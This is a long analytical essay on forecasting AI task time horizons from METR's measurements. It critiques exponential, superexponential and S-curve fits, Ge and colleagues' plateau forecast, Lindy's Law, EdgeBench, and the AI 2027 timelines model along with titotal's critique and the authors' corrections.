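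Comparing the prior and the posterior is therefore a direct check for circularity. Suppose a forecaster's prior gives a 20 percent chance of a singularity before 2030 and the posterior also gives 20 percent. It would be circular to report that METR's data imply a 20 percent chance, because the prior already gave that figure. In Moss's case, AI coding tools chose the priors, so they did not reflect a considered opinion. Moss thought they looked reasonable but did not test how the results changed with different ones.

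Moss estimated the linear trend's doubling time at 4.3 months, with a 95 percent range of 3.7 to 5.1, and METR gets about four months from a regression that uses no prior. Agreement between such different methods suggests that the data determined this number. METR's results thus contain information about the pace of growth but very little about when, if ever, horizons will become infinite. Valentin2026's table illustrates this, because the data can constrain the growth rate while $q$ and the singularity date increase together.

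The check can show that the data did not inform a parameter, but a posterior that differs from the prior doesn't prove that the curve is right. Von Foerster's population data would have narrowed a broad prior on the date of doomsday to within a decade or so, but population later departed from the hyperbola. Like his curve, Moss's singularity trend has a singularity no matter which date from the prior is used, so only comparing it with other trends can provide evidence on whether one will happen. The ceiling of the saturating trend deserves the same check.

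Kwa and colleagues give a reason to expect a singularity that doesn't rely on fitting curves. If developers build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can complete every task human experts can, with at least 50 percent success, its 50 percent horizon is infinite by definition, so the long-run trend would have to be faster than exponential. The trend wouldn't have to be hyperbolic, however. Horizons could grow exponentially until shortly before AGI and then jump, in which case earlier data would give no sign of the singularity.

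### Which held-out data test a forecast

Moss's predictive scores come from leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a statistical model predicts each result from all the others. In the usual version, the analyst holds back one system's results on one task, such as GPT-5's on a four-hour task. The model is still fitted to GPT-5's results on all the other tasks, which determine GPT-5's ability quite closely. The trend over time therefore adds little to the prediction, especially because the term $\varepsilon_s$ lets GPT-5's ability depart from the trend.

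The linear and quadratic trends would therefore score about the same even if one of them predicted next year's systems much better. The scores support Moss's claim that the four trends describe the existing data equally well, but they don't test forecasting. METR (2026) also used cross-validation in its note on modelling choices, holding back groups of similar tasks for one system at a time. That test compares ways of estimating horizons and doesn't show how they grow over time.

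Testing the trends as forecasts requires holding back later systems. Epoch AI did this with eight curves in the study that found evidence of acceleration. For METR's horizons, it fitted each curve to systems released up to January 2024, predicted the later ones, then added one more system and repeated the process. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors up to six months ahead. A pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, ranked first, ahead of a single straight line through the logarithms, but several accelerating curves also did well. Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

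This is much better evidence about forecasting than a leave-one-out score, and it counts against a single exponential since 2023. But a forecaster in January 2024 could not have known to draw a separate line for reasoning models, because OpenAI did not release the first reasoning model in METR's data until later that year. Epoch AI also required the quadratic and the other smooth curves to accelerate or stay straight. Only the curves made of two lines could slow down, and none of the eight curves had a ceiling, so the comparison could not have favoured a plateau.

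Six months is also a short time over which to tell these curves apart. Moss's linear and quadratic trends reach a one-month horizon only ten months apart, and a 125-year horizon two and a half years apart. Longer tests need horizons that METR can measure, but its tracking page warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. All three exponential forecasts for November 2026 in the table of starting dates are above that limit. That same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

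## The 2026 forecast that AI time horizons would level off

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the exponential growth of AI time horizons might already be over. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier systems, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and put the curve's inflection point at June 6, 2025. METR has since published horizons for newer systems, so we can check the forecast against data not used in the fit.

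### A ceiling of about four hours

The curve has three parameters:

$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

Here $h$ is the horizon, $d$ is the release date, $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for success rates, and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. The other two parameters set how fast the curve rises and when it reaches its inflection point. Any logistic curve has to level off, but the 2025 date for the inflection point came from the data, because the fit could have put it decades away and nearly matched an exponential.

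The evidence for that date is weak. Only three of the 15 systems came out after June 6, 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and xAI's Grok-4), so the case for a slowdown depends mostly on them. Ge and colleagues give no error range for the date. Logistic fits made too early also tend to put the inflection point near the end of the data, as happened with the simulated epidemic.

The paper doesn't state the ceiling, but we can work out a limit from its other figures. The mean squared error is 27.37 square minutes, so the squared errors for all 15 systems add up to about 411, and the curve can't miss any one system by more than about 20 minutes. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes, so the curve was no higher than about 157 minutes when it was released, two months after the inflection point. The curve was lower still at the inflection point, where it reaches half its ceiling, so the ceiling must be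 below about 5.3 hours. It is probably close to four hours, because o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5's 137 minutes in August suggest that the curve was near two hours in June.

### Why the S-curve had the smaller error

Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in this comparison. Both errors are in-sample, and the S-curve has three parameters while the exponential has two. METR's exponential also minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while the S-curve minimises squared errors in minutes. The comparison scores both in minutes, which they say isn't fair.

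Valentin2026's hyperbola had the same advantage, and gjm's correction cut the exponential's error by a factor of about 12, which is also the size of the S-curve's lead over METR's exponential. A large part of that lead could come from the change of scale, although the two data sets differ and a refitted exponential might still fit GPT-5.1-Codex-Max poorly.

Measuring errors in minutes also gives the latest systems nearly all the influence over which curve fits best. The original METR paper, by Kwa and colleagues, lists a horizon of 8.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Predicting a horizon of zero for this system would add only about 5 to the mean squared error, while missing GPT-5's horizon by 20 percent would add 50. An S-curve can therefore be badly wrong in percentage terms for most of the years before 2024 and still have the lowest error.

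### METR's appendix on plateaus

Ge and colleagues present their inflection point as a correction to METR. Citing an appendix to METR's paper, they write that METR had estimated a sigmoid, found an inflection point far in the future, and therefore ruled out a near-term plateau.

The appendix contains no such estimate, only METR's warning that the data give almost no basis for predicting a plateau.

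A fitted inflection point in 2025 doesn't contradict that warning, though it would contradict a claim that the inflection point is far off. Ge and colleagues come close to agreeing with the warning when they write that the data alone can't rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau. Their complaint about the emphasis of METR's paper is stronger, since METR plotted only a straight line and a hyperbola as alternatives and then extrapolated the exponential.

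### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues also propose a reason for growth to slow. Their second model splits a system's horizon into two parts:

$$h = \gamma_1\,b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\,r(d)\bigr)$$

The first part, $b$, is the base system's ability, which comes from its size and training data. The second, $r$, is the quality of its reasoning, and is zero for systems without reasoning training. Both follow S-curves over release date. On this account, base ability rose quickly and then flattened as further scaling became too expensive, but reasoning arrived with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and kept horizons growing. The fitted inflection points are November 21, 2024 for base ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning.

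They support the idea with a theorem about a simplified version, in which $k$ S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points multiply together:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \alpha \ge 2$$

Early on, every factor grows almost exponentially. When quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add, so the product grows like $e^{kx}$. Each time $x$ passes an inflection point, one factor flattens and stops contributing to growth. Once $x$ passes the last inflection point, the product stays between one quarter and 1. Ge and colleagues conclude that progress can continue exponentially until the final S-curve flattens, although they note that the growth rate declines as it does.

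That decline is a problem if the theorem is meant to explain METR's data. With three factors, the growth rate drops from three units to two and then to one, so the doubling time triples before the last factor flattens. A product of logistic curves can never grow at a rising percentage rate, because each factor's rate only falls. But METR's doubling times got shorter after 2024, which means the percentage growth rate rose.

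The model that Ge and colleagues fitted avoids this problem because its second factor includes a "1 +". As reasoning improves, that factor rises from 1 to $1 + \gamma_2$, and its percentage growth rate first rises and then falls. A series of such factors can produce steady exponential growth. If a new technology starts every two years and each one eventually makes horizons ten times as long, horizons grow about tenfold every two years until new technologies stop arriving.

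Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says that propellers, turbojets and later engines each raised the airspeed record until they reached their limits. He says the record has stayed at about 3,500 kilometres per hour because nobody had enough reason to build the next type of engine. While the record was still rising, a forecaster could not have predicted from the curve where it would stop. Ge and colleagues accept that the same applies to AI. They write that their model assumes a plateau if there are no new breakthroughs, and they leave it to others to judge whether a breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely.

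They also tried splines (flexible curves made of joined pieces) and exponentials for the two parts, and compared the errors:

| Curve | What the fit tried to match | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Horizons in minutes | 27 |
| Base and reasoning as S-curves | Results on individual tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 |
| Base and reasoning as splines | Results on individual tasks | 512 |
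| Base and reasoning as exponentials | Results on individual tasks | 2,875 |

Ge and colleagues take the gap between errors of 204 and 2,875 as a sign that S-shaped growth is more plausible than exponential growth. But the errors depend too heavily on the fitting method to rank the shapes. When $\gamma_2$ is close to zero, the pair of exponentials becomes a single exponential, so it could have matched METR's curve, with an error of about 340. Its actual error is eight times as large. The pair of S-curves could likewise have matched the single S-curve, but its error is seven times as large. Both pairs have these larger errors because the program fitted them to task results, while the table measures their errors against something else.

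### A sum of S-curves for famous AI systems

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) add S-curves together instead of multiplying them. They fitted the running total of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 with three logistic curves, one for each historical wave of AI research. The curve for the third wave, deep learning, has its inflection point in mid-2024 and a ceiling of about 1,665 systems. They conclude that this wave will fade around 2035 to 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough, and that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

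The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.9996, but a running total never falls and is usually smooth, so a curve with ten parameters should fit it closely. A rival formula, the log-periodic power law, scored 0.9995 and had almost the same Akaike information criterion, at 168.9 against 168.6. It comes from the study of financial bubbles and describes growth that speeds up towards a critical date. The record therefore isn't enough to distinguish a fading wave from growth approaching a critical date. The record is also a count of famous systems, which is a poor measure of what those systems can do.

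For what they call cross-validation, Jin and colleagues fitted single logistic curves to other records, such as the number of AI papers and the number of transistors on graphics chips. They did not hold back later years to test the fits. A logistic curve always levels off, so every fit was bound to show an eventual plateau. The timing could have differed, and AI papers did give a similar inflection point, in late 2024. But both dates fall suspiciously soon after the data end in 2023.

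### The forecast against later systems

Before Ge and colleagues released their paper, METR had already published a result above the likely ceiling of the paper's S-curve. METR added Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours, on December 19, 2025, according to the update log on its tracking page. That system isn't among the 15 in the fit.

Two later results were stronger. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and METR gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The last column of the table starts in April 2025 with o3's horizon of 121 minutes on METR's newer tasks and doubles it every 207 days.

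| System | Added to METR's page | Horizon | S-curve | Long-run exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 19, 2025 | About 5 hours | Below 5.3 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 20, 2026 | About 12 hours | Below 5.3 hours | 5.7 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 8, 2026 | At least 16 hours | Below 5.3 hours | 7.4 hours |

The comparison is somewhat biased against the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues used horizons from METR's original 170 tasks, and the newer suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent. Raising the highest possible ceiling by the same percentage gives about 8 hours. Opus 4.6's horizon is still above that, but a different sample of similar tasks could have halved it, so this result alone doesn't rule out the ceiling. Mythos Preview's horizon is at least twice the adjusted ceiling. Together, the two results make the ceiling that Ge and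 colleagues fitted very hard to defend.

METR's long-run exponential was also much too low, but the faster trend did better. Doubling Opus 4.5's horizon every 89 days, METR's rate since 2024, would have given about 9 hours by February 2026. That is reasonably close to 12 hours, given the size of the measurement errors.

The model that combines base ability and reasoning is harder to score. Ge and colleagues report that its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026. Earlier results can't show which forecast is more accurate, and both forecasts seem to have been too low.

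Later results may not separate them either, because METR can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. The figure for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound, and METR's tracking page gives no horizon for some systems, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian described METR's chart as ending with Claude Mythos in May. If later measurements clustered around 16 hours, the cause could be a plateau in AI or just a lack of longer tasks. The results so far rule out a plateau at four or five hours, but not one at 30 hours.

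### A demonstration of fragility

Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make a rigorous forecast, and they call continued exponential improvement plausible. Alexander leaves this out. He lists their paper first among S-curves that people announced too early, before the solar outlooks and the United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to stabilise.

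The forecast should be judged partly by its stated aim. A rival curve can show that the data don't settle a forecast, even if that curve's own prediction turns out to be wrong. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes that case better, because it fits four trends in the same way and doesn't favor any of them.

But Ge and colleagues also went beyond claiming fragility. They write in their abstract that the inflection point has already passed, and in their conclusion they describe growth as "plateauing or possibly linear". The version for the machine learning conference ICML repeats the claim about the inflection point, and its title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, turns the preprint's question into a statement. These claims are about how AI capabilities were actually growing, and the later horizons count against them. The conference version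 also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts, which is a good suggestion whichever curve one prefers.

### The rule that a trend lasts as long again

Alexander argues that the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. For people who can't do that, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, seven years before his essay, so he expects it to last about seven more. He puts the chance that the trend ends within two years at 22 percent.

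That figure doesn't require any data about AI beyond the starting date. Suppose we come across a trend at a random moment in its life, so that we are equally likely to be at any fraction of its total length. A trend that is now seven years old will end within two years only if it has already used up more than seven ninths of its life. The chance of that is

$$1 - \frac{7}{9} = \frac{2}{9} \approx 22\%.$$

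The chance that something of age $t$ will end within a further period $s$ is $1 - t/(t+s)$. This is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. In the general Pareto distribution, $t/(t+s)$ is raised to a power $a$, and a higher power makes long lifetimes rarer.

Alexander states that he is assuming a Pareto distribution, and admits that he doesn't know what this means for AI. Other distributions also give an average of seven more years:

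| Distribution of the remaining time | Which average is seven years | Chance of an end within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, exponent 1 | Median | 22 percent |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | Mean | 40 percent |
| Same chance of ending at every moment | Median | 18 percent |
| Same chance of ending at every moment | Mean | 25 percent |

With an exponent of 1, the mean remaining time is infinite, so "on average" must refer to the median. Someone who interpreted it as the mean and kept a Pareto distribution would get nearly twice Alexander's probability.

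The starting date matters just as much. Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible start, which would lower the chance to 18 percent. He also says to count from the last time the trend changed shape. METR's horizons began growing faster in 2024, and a two-year-old trend has a 50 percent chance of changing within two more years.

Even then, the trend could end because growth speeds up. The rule doesn't predict the direction of the change, so the 22 percent chance that the trend ends is not the chance of a plateau.

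The rule is more useful as a warning against announcing the end of a trend without a reason. It would have done better than the solar outlooks, but it would have done very badly on world population in 1960. The population growth rate had been rising for some two thousand years, so the rule would have given it about 1 chance in 670 of peaking within three years, and it peaked in 1963. We could test the rule properly by collecting many trends, looking at each on a date chosen in advance, and checking whether about 22 percent of the seven-year-old ones ended within two years. Alexander's examples don't provide such a test, because he chose trends that he already knew had outlasted their critics.

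### S-curves that passed a held-out test

S-curves can forecast well under favourable conditions. In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese company ByteDance, studied how an AI system's score rises while it works on a single long task. The group gave five systems 134 tasks in areas such as software engineering, scientific research and formal mathematics. Each system worked on each task for 12 hours, three times over, and received feedback along the way. The researchers then averaged the best score reached so far over all the tasks and fitted this curve:

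$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $S$ is the score after $t$ hours, $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and $\beta$ controls how steeply the score rises. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of time.

For the held-out test, the group fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and used it to predict the scores from then until hour 12. The typical error was below 1 point on a scale of 100 for all five systems, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.997. (The group notes that GPT-5.4 was less available in the second half of the experiment, which may partly explain why its scores deviated from the forecast.)

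This forecast was much easier than forecasting METR's horizons. The scores can't exceed 100, so it was safe to assume a ceiling. Averaging over 134 tasks also removed most of the noise. Individual tasks have curves with long plateaus and sudden jumps, and the fit improved steadily as the group averaged more tasks. METR's chart has only one point for each system, and that point could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The forecast also didn't extend far, because going from 6.5 hours to 12 is less than one doubling on a curve that depends on the logarithm of time.

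The test also does not show that the logistic form is the right one. When the group fitted several curves to the full records, the logistic had a typical error of 0.390 points, and three other S-curves had errors between 0.398 and 0.404. A straight line in the logarithm of time, which has no ceiling, did clearly worse, with an error of 0.717. But since even that error is below 1 point, a forecast error below 1 point is weak evidence about the height of the ceiling.

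The group prefers the logistic curve because of a theory about how the systems learn. The theory treats a task as many connected parts, where solving one part helps the system solve the neighbouring ones. Progress is slow when the system has solved few parts, fastest in the middle, and slow again when few parts remain. This gives the group a reason to choose an S-curve besides its fit to the data, although they would need to test the theory separately.

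The same study reports that the speed of learning grew exponentially from one system to the next, roughly doubling every three months among frontier systems released since September 2025. That record covers less than a year, but it shows how an exponential and a curve that levels off can both describe AI progress. Each system's score on a fixed set of tasks levels off during a run, while newer systems learn faster.

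## The AI 2027 timelines model

The best-known forecast based on METR's horizons supports *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the project, and Scott Alexander helped write the scenario. In the scenario, an AI company has a "superhuman coder" by March 2027, which speeds up AI research until AI systems far surpass people. Unlike the S-curve of February 2026, which levelled off far too soon, the forecast gave nearly half of its weight to a curve that reaches infinity in less than four years.

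Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define a superhuman coder as an AI system that does the work of a company's best engineer 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer. They estimated its arrival date with two models. The simpler model extends METR's time horizons, and the other starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks and adds time for the abilities it leaves out. Both forecasters got a median date in 2027 from the simpler model. Lifland's overall median, which also allowed for factors outside the models, was 2030.

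### Three curves and their weights

The time-horizon model starts in April 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 80 percent success. The first doubling takes a median of 4.5 months, with an 80 percent range of 2.5 to 9 months. That median is a compromise between METR's long-run rate of about seven months and the faster pace since 2024. The two forecasters disagreed widely about the horizon a superhuman coder needs, with Jurkovic's median at 1.5 months and Lifland's at 10 years (at 2,000 working hours to a year).

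Each simulation uses an exponential, superexponential or subexponential growth curve. Each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before on the superexponential curve, and 10 percent more on the subexponential curve. The last three columns below show how long each curve takes to reach a target when the first doubling takes 4.5 months, leaving out the model's other adjustments.

| Curve | Weight (Lifland, Jurkovic) | 1.5-month horizon | 10-year horizon | Infinite horizon |
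|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 45%, 50% | 45 months | 73 months | Never |
| Superexponential | 45%, 40% | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| Subexponential | 10%, 10% | 71 months | 168 months | Never |

Spreading the weight over several curves makes it clear that the forecast is underdetermined. But Lifland and Jurkovic set the weights by judgement and did not adjust them according to how well each curve fit METR's record, so the weights are a prior never updated on the data. None of the curves has a ceiling, so every simulation eventually produces a superhuman coder, even if late. The model is therefore circular in the strict sense about whether one will ever arrive.

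The model then adds a speed-up from AI-assisted research, whichever curve the simulation uses. In Lifland's median case, AI tools make algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder exists. The model averages this factor with the growth of computing power, which AI doesn't speed up, so even the "exponential" curve accelerates in calendar time.

### Why the fast curve ends after 45 months

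In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. One of its main targets was the end date of the superexponential curve. Write $T_0$ for the first doubling time and $\alpha$ for the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. All the doublings together take

$$T_0 + T_0(1-\alpha) + T_0(1-\alpha)^2 + \dots = \frac{T_0}{\alpha} = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}.$$

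Counting from April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029. Neither the starting horizon nor the target appears in the formula. A forecaster could require a horizon of a trillion years, and this curve would still get there before the end date. After $t$ months, the horizon in minutes is

$$H(t) = \frac{15}{(1 - t/45)^{6.6}},$$

which is the hyperbolic law with $b$ at about 0.15.

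A Reddit user changed the model's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most common arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

A 15-nanosecond horizon is 60 billion times shorter than a 15-minute one, a gap of about 36 doublings. On the superexponential curve, starting that far back delays the arrival of a 10-year horizon by only eight months, because the later doublings take almost no time. On the exponential curve, the delay is more than 13 years. The test shows that METR's measurement of the current horizon has very little influence on when superhuman coding arrives in the superexponential simulations.

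The test doesn't prove that the model as a whole is insensitive to the data. The median moved from 2027 to 2035 because more than half of the simulations used other curves. The doubling time of 4.5 months also came largely from METR, and changing it changes the result considerably. The forecasters' range for it ran from 2.5 months, which makes the horizon infinite after 25 months, to 9 months, which makes it infinite after 90. The test also doesn't rule out superexponential growth.

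AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* confirms the formula but objects to the test. It argues that the doubling time on a superexponential curve depends on how capable AI already is. Lowering the starting horizon should therefore shift the whole curve later, so that the doubling time is still 4.5 months when AI reaches a 15-minute horizon. By that rule, a system with a 15-nanosecond horizon would start with a doubling time of about 16 years and reach an infinite horizon in about 163 years.

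This is a fair reply to the nanosecond test, since nobody would expect such a primitive system to improve that quickly. But the end date then depends on two numbers, the current doubling time and the 10 percent. METR's data provide some evidence about the doubling time. The 10 percent was a round figure, and the original model gave it no range of uncertainty. With 5 percent, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months, and with 15 percent after 30.

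### Two good fits and a backward projection

To show how little the data constrain the choice of curve, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data. The best-fitting superexponential had a first doubling time of 4.6 months, with each later doubling 8.4 percent shorter than the one before, which makes the horizon infinite before 2030. The other curve, on which the logarithm of the horizon follows a quadratic, as in one of Moss's trends, matched the data about equally well but gave a horizon of a few months in 2030. Without endorsing either, titotal then listed six defensible curves, with superhuman coders arriving within a year, in about ten years or never. AI Futures Project liked that part of the critique and wrote that it would have suited the project's own blog.

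The critique also ran the model backwards in time. This gave a research speed-up of about 0.6 for 2022, although a factor that compares progress with and without AI tools should not fall below 1 unless the tools slow progress. Jurkovic had estimated that the tools of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 percent faster, but the formula implied a far bigger change over those years. With the speed-up included, the superexponential curve also fit METR's older horizons poorly.

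Both problems came largely from a mistake in the code. Lifland had meant the *extra* speed, the factor minus 1, to grow by a constant percentage as research advanced, but the code made the whole factor grow that way. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the program multiplied the speed of algorithmic progress by 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. After the correction, the factor no longer falls below 1 in the past, and the superexponential curve matches the older horizons much better. AI Futures Project attributes the good match largely to luck, because nobody had checked it before publication.

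The corrected exponential fits the older horizons worse than the superexponential does, but it is at a disadvantage because it uses a recent doubling time of 4.5 months. GPT-3, which had an 80 percent horizon of about two seconds, came out about 58 months before the model's starting date. Without any speed-up from research, the superexponential puts the two-second horizon 69 months before that date, and the 4.5-month exponential puts it 40 months before. An exponential that doubles every 7.5 months, METR's long-run rate for 80 percent horizons, puts it 66 months before, which is closer to GPT-3's release than either. The backward projection therefore gives no reason to prefer accelerating growth to a slower exponential.

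### A ceiling set above the target

Lifland preferred the second model, which starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks for AI. Lifland and Jurkovic set a target score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could average. The best AI score was about 0.6. They assumed scores would follow a logistic curve, which needs a ceiling, and they chose the ceiling themselves. They treated it as uncertain, using a bell curve centred on 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25.

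The curve passes the target of 1.5 in 2026 if its ceiling is 2.0, but never reaches it if the ceiling is 1.4. The chosen distribution allows only about a 2 percent chance of a ceiling below the target, so the forecasters had nearly settled whether AI would reach it before fitting anything. They reported that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved the date by only about half a year, which is true of the ceilings they tried, all well above 1.5. When titotal let a program choose the ceiling, it came out barely above the scores AI had already reached. titotal doesn't take that result seriously either, because a logistic fitted this early often flattens immediately.

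A forecaster can use outside knowledge to set a ceiling. Lifland and Jurkovic had METR's estimates of how high scores could go on each task. The midpoints of those estimates average 1.67, which supports a ceiling above 1.5, but the margin is only 0.17, compared with 0.5 for a ceiling of 2.0.

The logistic curve did not directly affect the simulations, because each forecaster used judgement to set the range of dates for reaching 1.5. Lifland's range was September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's was August 2025 to November 2026. The project says the curve informed these ranges, and it has since made this clearer in the text. It also agrees that the RE-Bench step served little purpose, and it dropped the step from its next model.

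### The case for accelerating horizons

In 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons for using a superexponential curve. METR's doubling time had shortened since 2024, and for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. A footnote added a third reason, that companies had begun releasing systems sooner after training them. The project withdrew this reason after titotal showed that it counted against the curve, because a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is.

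The later reply relies mainly on two conceptual arguments. The first is the one that Kwa and colleagues made, that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition. The project adds that if developers can build such a system with a finite amount of effective compute, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. (Effective compute is the amount of computing a developer would need to match a system's performance using the training methods of a fixed year.)

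Lifland thinks a superhuman AI is more likely to have an infinite horizon than an extremely long finite one, though he does not rule out the latter. He imagines human coders sped up a hundredfold. If a coder has a 2 percent chance of finishing a task in one attempt, can make 100 attempts in the time allowed, and can recognise success, the chance of finishing is about 87 percent. That would exceed the 80 percent threshold for tasks of any length at which the 2 percent chance still applied.

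Even if he is right, horizons might not start to accelerate until just before the end. The project accepts that this is conceivable but doubts that the change would be so abrupt.

Its second argument, about the acceleration itself, is that very long tasks break down into smaller ones, and each level calls for the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. Short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, which a system has to acquire piece by piece. An AI that learns to plan well should therefore improve on very long tasks of many lengths at once. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* similarly argues that a good human coder can write long programs as well as short ones. METR's human testers did fail more often on longer tasks, though poor motivation may explain some of that.

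The argument makes acceleration plausible, but it doesn't justify a constant rate of 10 percent. Lifland once estimated the relative difficulty of different doublings without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. When he compared steps of hours with steps of weeks, his answers implied that each doubling was about 7 percent easier than the last. When he compared weeks with years, they implied about 30 percent. By his own intuition, the model's curve accelerates too early and then not sharply enough. He kept it because he found no better curve that was as simple.

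The late part of the curve is the least believable, according to titotal. With the median values, horizons grow from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, even before the research speed-up is applied. That is hardly enough time to train a new system, let alone come up with the ideas for one.

### What the authors changed

Besides correcting the code, the authors apologised for a widely shared chart. Its caption said that each doubling got 15 percent easier, a rule that leads to an infinite horizon. But the chart didn't come from the model, and a separate error had replaced the rule with a different formula. On the chart's curve, the logarithm of the horizon grew slightly faster than exponentially, but the horizon never became infinite. The authors found this error themselves, well after the critique. Until then, Alexander and Kokotajlo had cited new METR results as agreeing with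 the chart, which shows how hard it is to tell such curves apart by eye.

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, partly in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. The revision replaced the fixed 10 percent figure with a range. It also made superexponential growth more likely to begin as horizons got longer, so only a quarter of simulations started with it. A better treatment of diminishing returns in research had a larger effect, delaying the time-horizon model's median by 13 months.

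AI Futures Project reports that corrections from both critics, along with a few of its own, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. They also lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to about 30. The coding mistake alone accounted for nine months of the shift in the median.

The authors still judged the main conclusion sound, because they had claimed only that 2027 was a plausible year, and a 30 percent chance is enough for that. They also argued that people have to rely on some forecast, and that an imperfect model is a better guide than intuition alone. Someone who starts law school without thinking about AI, for example, is in effect betting that it won't transform legal work soon.

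That defends publishing the model and taking 2027 seriously. It is a weaker defence of the 30 percent, which still depends on the weights. Lifland accepts that arrival by the end of 2027 is much less likely for someone who is confident that horizons have no acceleration of their own, but he now thinks 45 percent was too little weight for the superexponential curve. He and his colleagues say that METR's data are not strong evidence for or against that curve, and that the conceptual arguments count for more. The acceleration is therefore an explicit assumption, and people who reject those arguments can reasonably reject the early dates too.

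### Later models and moving medians

A new model followed around the turn of the year, with a slightly easier milestone called the "automated coder". This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the automated-coder medians before and after its April revision. The first row below gives the overall medians for a superhuman coder.

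| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

Newspapers reported the later forecast dates published in January as a retreat. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says the articles contained substantial errors. The dates had moved later, but by April they had returned to about where they started.

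The medians moved with the forecasters' estimates of how fast horizons were doubling. The estimate was originally 4.5 months and had risen to between 5.5 and 6 months by December 2025. In April 2026, after METR updated its task suite and measured new systems such as Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo used 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. If horizons grow exponentially with his new doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

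Estimates of the current pace can be fragile. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, its 80 percent horizon was 26 minutes. Measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, that is a doubling time of seven months. Measured from the start of the simulations on April 1, it is a little over five. (The project's reply gives about four, apparently because it counts one month too few.)

By August 2026, AI Futures Project said its use of time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and different views about superexponential growth lead to vastly different dates. The project therefore added two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the project prefers, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

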